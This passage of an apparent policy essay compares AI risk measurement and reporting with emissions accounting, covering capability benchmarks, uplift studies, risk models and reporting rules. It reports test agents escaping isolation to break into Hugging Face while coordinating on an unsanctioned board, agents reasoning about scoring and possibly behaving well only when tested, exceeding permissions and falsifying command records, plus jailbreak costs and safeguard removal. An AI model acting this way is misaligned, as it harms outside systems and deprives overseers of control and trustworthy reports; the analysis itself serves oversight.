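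The trend in time horizons is more robust than the levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizon, like an emissions inventory, is therefore better for tracking change than for comparing levels.

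It also has a version of the base-year problem. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available to test, just as a company may no longer have the old fuel records it needs to recalculate its base year.

Software tasks with checkable answers are only part of what a model can do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times the horizon OpenAI had observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. Some of this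 gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam didn't use METR's direct measurements. But a criminal's work is messy, like a company's, so a large gap between tests and practice would matter for risk.

Even an exact time horizon would measure a model's skill at software work rather than the risk it poses. A model with a 27-hour horizon could use the same skill to repair a hospital's network or to break into it.

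### How the test setup moves a score

A capability score describes a model together with the software that runs it. The organization ARC Prize uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, to test how well AI systems explore and plan. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *Results* shows the 100% score.

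ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses an earlier model to explain the difference between the standard and adapted setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
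|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 score on the standard setup comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable leads GPT-6.2 by almost nine points on the standard setup and trails it by about two on the adapted one, so which model looks more capable depends on the setup. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup also depended on reasoning effort, rising from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored above 96% at every effort level.

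In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to the technology site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

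The higher score is usually more relevant to a risk assessment, because an attacker will use whatever setup works. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a low score on a test of intelligence. A developer has less reason to look for two missing settings when its model scores low on a test of help with biological weapons, because that result is good news for the developer.

Elicitation is even harder if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A model that reasons about its scoring could also work out which result the testers want.

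OpenAI responded with a new test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That result could mean that Astra learned to respect limits, or that it recognized the test, which resembles a well-known incident, and behaved well only for the occasion. Measuring emissions from diesel doesn't raise this problem, because the fuel gives off the same amount of carbon dioxide whether or not anyone is checking. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its behaviour in ordinary use.

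Tests also become too easy quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's spring 2026 models scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with the adapted setup. The software developer Willison noted that OpenAI's best score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 78.5% to 100% between July and September. On the harder ExploitGym, it rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, which left room to measure further progress. But ExploitGym scores can't continue the ExploitBench series, because 42% on one test has no known equivalent on the other.

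### How much a model helps a novice

Uplift studies compare what people achieve with a model to what similar people achieve without one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Uplift is a closer measure of risk than a model's own score because it also depends on whether people can ask the right questions and judge the answers.

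These novices worked at a computer, though, and making a pathogen also requires laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half the participants could use AI models and half could use only the internet. All attempted five laboratory tasks that together form a model workflow for reverse genetics, a way of producing viruses from genetic material. The number of people who completed the whole workflow did not differ significantly between the groups.

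The two studies differed in participants, models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that "uplift" isn't a single quantity. A developer could report a fourfold effect or no detectable effect, depending on whether it tested knowledge or practical skill. A standard would have to specify the tasks, the participants' background, the time allowed and the tools the comparison group may use.

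It would also have to deal with delay. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, and it tested models from mid-2025. Developers now release new models every few months and could hardly repeat such a trial for each one.

Even a precise ratio leaves out the starting probability. A model that quadruples the chance of success could raise it from one in a million to four in a million, or from 10% to 40%. These probabilities also don't account for how many people would try.

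### Counting incidents

Incidents are more like emissions than forecasts are, because they have already happened. A fair comparison needs a rate, since a widely used model has more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose one developer records 20 incidents in ten billion conversations and another records five in one billion. The second has a quarter as many incidents but a higher rate, at five per billion conversations compared with two.

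A developer that monitors its users closely will find more misuse than one that doesn't, even if both define an incident the same way. Many cyberattacks can also stay hidden, because victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation and can only report attacks they notice. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes. A rising count of reported attacks may therefore mean more attacks or better detection.

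Counts are least informative about catastrophes. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/n, assuming that events are independent and the rate stays constant. No AI system has caused a million deaths in the four years since ChatGPT came out, but on that record alone, the rate of such events could still be as high as 0.75 a year. To show from counts alone that the rate is below 0.01 a year, researchers would need 300 years without such an event, with models that stayed the same.

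Nobody believes the rate is 0.75, but the reasons for doubting it come from knowledge of how catastrophes happen, which an incident count doesn't include. Incident rates suit harms that are frequent and visible, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

### Expected harm

A risk model puts such knowledge into numbers. In its simplest form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

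This formula multiplies three factors, as the emissions formula does, but its factors are much less certain. If a haulier's three factors are each 2% too high, its emissions total is about 6% too high. For a cyberattack, a tenfold uncertainty in each factor would be unsurprising.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| Probability of success | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
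| Harm per success | $1 million | $3.2 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $32 million | $1 billion |

The extremes differ by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, but they are unlikely because all three factors would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the errors are independent and lognormal, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Each tenfold range is one unit wide on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73. The combined range therefore spans a factor of 10^1.73, or about 54, from roughly $4.3 million to $232 million.

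Independence is a generous assumption, because experts who overrate a model's hacking ability will probably also overestimate how many criminals use it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Correlated errors like these widen the range again towards a thousandfold.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns the formula into a procedure. The modeller chooses representative scenarios, estimates the harm without AI, and then asks experts how much each factor would change if a model could pass a given test. Experts give a best guess and a range. A computer then picks a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of possible harm instead of a single number.

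*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It splits each attack into steps that must all succeed. If three steps have success rates of 80%, 50% and 50%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If AI raises both of the weaker steps to 60%, the attack succeeds 28.8% of the time, so two modest improvements make it 44% more likely to succeed.

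The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because the work was laborious. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), with reasons, in two rounds. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and a human reviewer looked for implausible answers.

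In the scenario where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. An insurer would calculate a very different premium depending on which group the developer had asked.

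In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and lowered them in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to an artifact of the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the worst outcomes and so lowered the average.

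Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but defend publishing them because experts can use them to see where they disagree. That is an advantage over the verbal ratings developers now publish. Two experts who both write "moderate" may discover, once they give numbers, that they agree on an attack's chance of success but differ tenfold on the number of attackers.

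Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts the likelihood and severity of harm into broad bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten. Experts find it easier to agree on a band than on a number, but two models in the same band can differ almost tenfold in likelihood.

### How a risk differs from a tonne

Apart from some Scope 3 forecasts, an emissions inventory describes a year that has ended, while a statement about AI risk concerns what someone might do with a model. Such a statement can prove wrong even if the developer followed every rule.

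Tonnes of emissions can also be added, so two hauliers that emit 300 tonnes each emit 600 together. No single rule of addition works for the risks from AI models. Suppose each of two models gives a criminal group a 1% yearly chance of carrying out the same attack. If the group would succeed with one model exactly when it would succeed with the other, the combined chance is still 1%. If the models help in different circumstances, the chance could be 2%, or higher if the group uses them together.

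Converting different harms into one unit is harder than converting greenhouse gases. Once a time horizon is chosen, physics determines a gas's warming potential, but no such relation exists between deaths and dollars. California's law treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries like more than $1 billion in damage, which works out to $20 million per death. The survey behind *Unmitigated?* pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Nobody meant either pair as an exchange rate, but a common unit would need one, and these two differ by a factor of 200. A standard could avoid the problem by reporting deaths and financial losses separately, but it would then have no total.

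A risk that depends on safeguards can also rise suddenly, even though the model hasn't changed, if someone finds a way past a filter or steals the model and runs it without one. A yearly risk figure could therefore be out of date within a day.

A single expected value would also hide the risk of rare disasters. Suppose criminals use one model for $100 million worth of small frauds every year, while another model carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Both have an expected harm of $100 million a year. An insurer could cover the first out of premiums, but the second would look harmless in most centuries and then bankrupt the insurer. In the ransomware study, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that the average lay above the 75th percentile of the distribution. A useful report would therefore also have to state the chance of very large losses.

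### Forecasts that other industries standardize

A standard is still possible, because other industries have standardized forecasts of events they hope will never happen. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or more than 114,000 years of flying. No manufacturer can test for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components.

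Nuclear engineers estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, using expert judgment where data are missing. Core damage may not harm the public, but it is easier to estimate than deaths. An AI standard could likewise estimate how often an intermediate event would happen, such as an outsider getting past all of a model's safeguards. Insurers use computer models to simulate thousands of possible hurricane seasons, and EU rules require them to hold enough capital to cover losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years.

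The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Pumps and valves have long failure records, and hurricanes, unlike attackers, don't pick the weakest targets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts aviation's historical data and known failure modes with AI systems that are new, opaque and fast-changing. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware study mentions a criminal group that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it, so a model built on past attacks may misjudge future ones.

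A more modest standard could standardize the inputs and leave the result uncertain. For capability tests, it could set a common setup and a minimum effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and require developers to publish their best score beside the standard one, as ARC Prize does. For risk models, it could prescribe the scenarios, the baseline number of attacks, the harm per successful attack, the method for choosing experts and the format of the uncertainty range.

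Shared inputs would help because their errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose two developers use the prescribed values for attempts and harm, and estimate that an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with one model and 6% with the other. The second model's expected harm is three times the first's, whether there are 100 attempts a year or 1,000. If each probability is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of 10^√2, or about 26. The uncertainty is probably smaller if the same experts judge both models, because a panel that overestimates one probability will tend to overestimate the other. The Protocol relies on the same effect when it requires every company to use a 100-year warming potential for methane.

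An insurer could use such a ratio to charge the second developer more than the first, provided criminals don't favor one model, which would make the assumption of equal attempts wrong. The insurer couldn't use the ratio to decide how many dollars to charge. A legislature couldn't use it to determine whether either model exceeds a limit on expected harm, because that depends on the absolute figure, which still contains the shared errors.

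## Which company would report which part of AI risk

Even if AI companies agreed on how to calculate a risk, they would still have to decide which company should report it. For emissions, the obvious starting point is whoever operates the chimney or exhaust pipe that each tonne comes from. Harm from AI often has no such starting point, because one company may train a model, a second may connect it to its payment system, and a third may lose money as a result.

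### The companies in the chain

Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computing power used to train and run models. A developer typically uses a new model internally before selling access to it. Other companies build products on the developer's service, and some modify the model for their own purposes. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model.

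| Part of the chain | What the company controls | What it can at best influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or cloud supplier | Whom it sells to, the security of its data centres | What customers train and run |
| Developer, internal use | Test environments, permissions, monitoring | Flaws in other firms' software |
| Developer, public service | The model, its filters, customer accounts | What customers build and do with it |
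| Company building on the model | Its product, the permissions it gives the model | Flaws in the underlying model |
| Company modifying the model | Its own changes | Inherited flaws, later use by others |
| User of downloaded weights | Its own use and safeguards | Inherited flaws |

Some frameworks already cover this chain. Partnership on AI's draft includes questions about a company's value chain, both upstream and downstream. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank causes the harm. A developer that ignored signs of the bias may contribute to it, and the cloud company that hosts the system may only be linked to it. These categories help decide what each company should do, but they don't determine how much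 of the risk each should report.

Saeri and colleagues cite the Protocol's scopes as a precedent, but no one seems to have published a scheme for assigning AI risks to them. For example, Scope 1 could cover the AI systems a company runs itself, Scope 2 the models it buys access to, and Scope 3 whatever else its suppliers and customers do with AI. A haulage company that pays for a model to plan its routes would then report the model's risks under Scope 2, and the developer would report them under Scope 1.

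The mapping is imperfect because a power station emits the same amount per unit of electricity whatever the customer does with it, whereas a model becomes more dangerous if the haulier lets it issue payments. Neither the developer nor the haulier could calculate the whole risk alone. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer knows more about how a system was trained, while the company deploying it knows more about its inputs and outputs.

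### Where existing law draws the lines

The EU AI Act separates models from the systems that companies build on them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model is responsible for the chatbot, while the model's provider keeps the duties for the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider keeps those duties even if it uploads the model to a repository that someone else hosts.

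A company that modifies a model also becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the European Commission's rule of thumb, which is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the new provider's duties cover only its modification. The one-third threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

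Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, because fine-tuning that removes this model's safeguards might take less than 3 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the original compute. A company that did this might count as a provider under the general test, because it had raised the systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. A dangerous modification that takes little compute may therefore have no provider responsible for it.

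California treats a developer's internal use of its models separately, through confidential summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the wording of SB 53 quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

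The word "any" leaves a gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip or weaken its risk assessments if the reporting duty depends on them and the law sets no minimum content. A gas company would likewise have an incentive not to look for leaks if it had to report only the ones it chose to look for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

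The July 2026 break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models exploited a flaw in a software server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

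Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. In the table, each company reports what it controls. The haulage company represents an outside deployer that uses the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Company | What it would report | What it would need from others |
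|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The failed isolation, the models involved, the agents' known actions | Which outside systems the agents damaged |
| Hugging Face | The systems and data the attackers reached, the flaws they used | Which model was behind the attack |
| Haulage company | No incident of its own, only the permissions it gives the model | Whether the commercial version could behave the same way |

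Existing law required much less of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, in four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in arguably met some of these conditions, but it is doubtful that it met all of them. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

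If the incident had qualified, California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI published its first account. Arnold and Llerena add that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

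Hugging Face knew a lot about the damage but little about its source. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company couldn't yet tell whether the agents ran on a commercial service whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a downloadable model. The haulage company would have had even less information. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how the commercial version would behave.

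OpenAI's own records were also incomplete. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but a small part of the activity was missing from the data, and METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some commands they ran, though only on a small scale. An auditor checking a haulier's emissions doesn't face this problem, because trucks can't alter fuel invoices.

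### What counts as an incident

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

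These are allegations, but the two counts illustrate why a reporting rule would need to define an incident. Otherwise, a developer could change its total by changing the definition. The break-in could count as one attack, as violations by 700 agents, or as a separate incident for each outside service the agents entered.

The rule would also have to cover events that harm nobody outside the company. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation gained administrator access to OpenAI's software server. Staff who investigated an alert the next day advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. A rule based on control would include this event, but a rule based on outside harm would miss it, even though it was a more useful warning than the break-in because it came first.

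### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could connect the two investigations because files its agents had left behind contained the credentials stolen from Hugging Face. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on private servers, the model's developer would have had no such files. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so in the criminal's case the reporting period might never begin.

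PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models that pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model must still assess what could happen after release, but it can't watch users' accounts or withdraw copies already downloaded.

The closest parallel in the Protocol is a truck manufacturer's forecast of the diesel its trucks will burn. The manufacturer knows how many trucks it sold and how much fuel they use per kilometre, but a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know how many copies are running, because one download can lead to thousands of copies or none. Suppose the developer estimates that between 10,000 and a million copies are running, and that between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of them are used for a serious crime. That gives between 0.1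 and 1,000 such copies, a range so wide that the developer could defend almost any number.

The developer can report more reliably on what it knew at the time of release. Since some users will remove the model's safeguards, the developer can remove them itself by fine-tuning, then test the model and report how well it performs on dangerous tasks. It can also report what it did to make the safeguards harder to remove. An auditor could repeat these tests on the published weights, which is harder with a commercial model whose developer controls access.

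### When several companies report the same risk

Scope 3 allows several companies to count the same emissions because each can help reduce them, and this reasoning applies well to AI. Better isolation at OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, but so could earlier repairs to the software server or to Hugging Face's systems.

Suppose an attack has to get past one safeguard at each of three companies, and each safeguard independently fails one time in ten. The attack succeeds one time in 1,000. Any company that halves its safeguard's failure rate halves the risk, so each company has a good reason to act even though it controls only one safeguard.

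But neither the risks nor the reductions that the companies report can be added together. If all three report the same risk of one in 1,000, the sum is three in 1,000, three times the real figure. If all three halve their failure rates, each can claim a 50% reduction, for a total of 150%, while the actual risk falls by 87.5%.

Overlapping reports would also require guesswork. The haulage company has no test results of its own for the model it uses, so it might multiply its spending on AI by an average number of incidents per dollar. If it paid more for a safer model, its reported risk would rise, just as the truck manufacturer's reported emissions rose when it paid extra for cleaner steel. Gillenwater's objection that Scope 3 boundaries are too expansive would be stronger for AI, because even the developer can't reliably quantify most of the risks.

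### Reporting what a company controls

Alternatively, each company could report only on what it controls and pass on the facts that its suppliers and customers need. A developer would tell customers which version it tested, with which safeguards, and what had gone wrong. Customers would tell the developer about failures in use. The haulage company could then describe its own permissions and refer to the developer's tests without estimating anything about the model. The emissions ledger that Kaplan and Ramanna proposed also passes information from seller to buyer, but that information is a number of tonnes, which the buyer can add to its own.

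This system depends on companies passing on bad news promptly. Hugging Face didn't learn which company's agents had attacked it until a week after the intrusion ended, and then only because OpenAI investigated and got in touch. Developers may also want to keep test details secret, for good or bad reasons. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting how officials can share what they learn about a developer's internal use of AI, even though federal agencies may be better placed to act on that information.

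A narrow boundary also gives companies a reason to move risk outside it. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that a company that sells a fossil fuel asset moves the climate risk to the buyer without reducing it. Similarly, a developer could stop running a dangerous model on its own servers, publish the weights and report fewer incidents. The rule would therefore have to treat publishing the weights as something the developer controls, and require a full assessment at publication.

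With that addition, reporting by control is the better basis for any figure that an insurer or regulator will use, because each company would report things it can observe. The broader view behind Scope 3 is still useful for a written account of what a company could do about risks elsewhere in the chain. A cloud supplier might explain how it checks customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, without trying to calculate how much harm their models will do.

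## Who could write a shared method for AI risk, and whether to do so now

Even if each company reports only on what it controls, readers need to know how it tested its model to use the results. No organization has written a method for calculating AI risk the way the Protocol does for emissions. Several have standardized smaller parts of the job, such as the details a developer gives about a test, the questions in the test or a company's internal procedures.

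### STREAM, a standard for describing tests

One of the most detailed efforts is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a checklist for describing, in a safety report, tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not uplift studies. The team includes researchers from the research institute GovAI, METR, and SecureBio, which designs tests of biological knowledge. They revised the checklist after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

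STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions and the scoring method |
| Elicitation | Which safeguards were active and how testers brought out the model's ability |
| Performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
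| Baseline | How well human experts did |
| Interpretation | What evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the full criterion. For test size, the minimum is stating how many questions the model answered. If the developer used part of a longer test, it must also give the original number and explain how it chose the questions, since picking only the hardest would lower the model's score.

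Under another criterion, developers report which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In STREAM's example, science and engineering undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so the developer would need to run further tests.

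Some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can omit them without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and earn a perfect score, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

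### What STREAM revealed about three safety reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports predate STREAM, so the results show what developers did without it.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and eight of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19. Because the reports had different strengths, developers could improve a lot by copying one another. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one earned full credit for eight. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what would prove its conclusion wrong.

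OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's version, models had to pick the single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which models have to find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3, possibly because scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling.

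Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

The grading involved judgement. Two of the three graders independently graded most of the tests, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. All three graders had helped write STREAM. They chose unusually detailed reports, so the typical safety report of the time was probably worse.

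### Shared tests

The consortium MLCommons goes further than STREAM by standardizing the test itself. Its AILuminate benchmark sorts hazards into 12 categories and has more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons. Half the prompts are public for practice, and the other half are private for the official test. An automated system grades the answers. Several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under normal use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

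MLCommons also has an early version of a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as in normal use, and 35 dropped to a lower grade. The automated grader made many mistakes, though, with a reported "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%.

Suppose these are the shares of unsafe answers that the grader passes and of safe answers that it fails. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are unsafe, the grader fails 350 answers, of which 83 are unsafe and 267 are safe. If 200 are unsafe, it fails 403. The second model gives twice as many unsafe answers, but its result is only 15% worse. A shared grader can therefore rank models correctly and still badly misstate the difference between them.

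The research organization FAR.AI measures what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably, a unit that means something outside the test. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An insurer could understand that difference, but the cost falls as soon as somebody publishes a cheaper attack.

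### Guidance from industry and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has advised its members and others on measuring compute, assessing capabilities and using third-party assessors. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that reports on biological evaluations name the models tested and describe the expertise of any human participants. These recommendations overlap with STREAM.

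In the United States, the work falls to a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In January 2026 it issued a draft on running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. In November 2026 it released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

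CAISSI also helps build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognized it as potentially dangerous.

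The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide builds on NIST's January draft and, unlike the Corporate Standard, treats comparability as a design principle. But it leaves out uplift studies, tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results, which are the parts most needed to estimate risk.

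ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint standards on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms. MLCommons took its definition of a jailbreak from a forthcoming update of 22989 and designed its benchmark to supply evidence for audits under 42001.

European standards have the clearest route into law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them for the AI Act through a joint committee. The European Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows that this presumption covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, such as software for screening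 job applicants.

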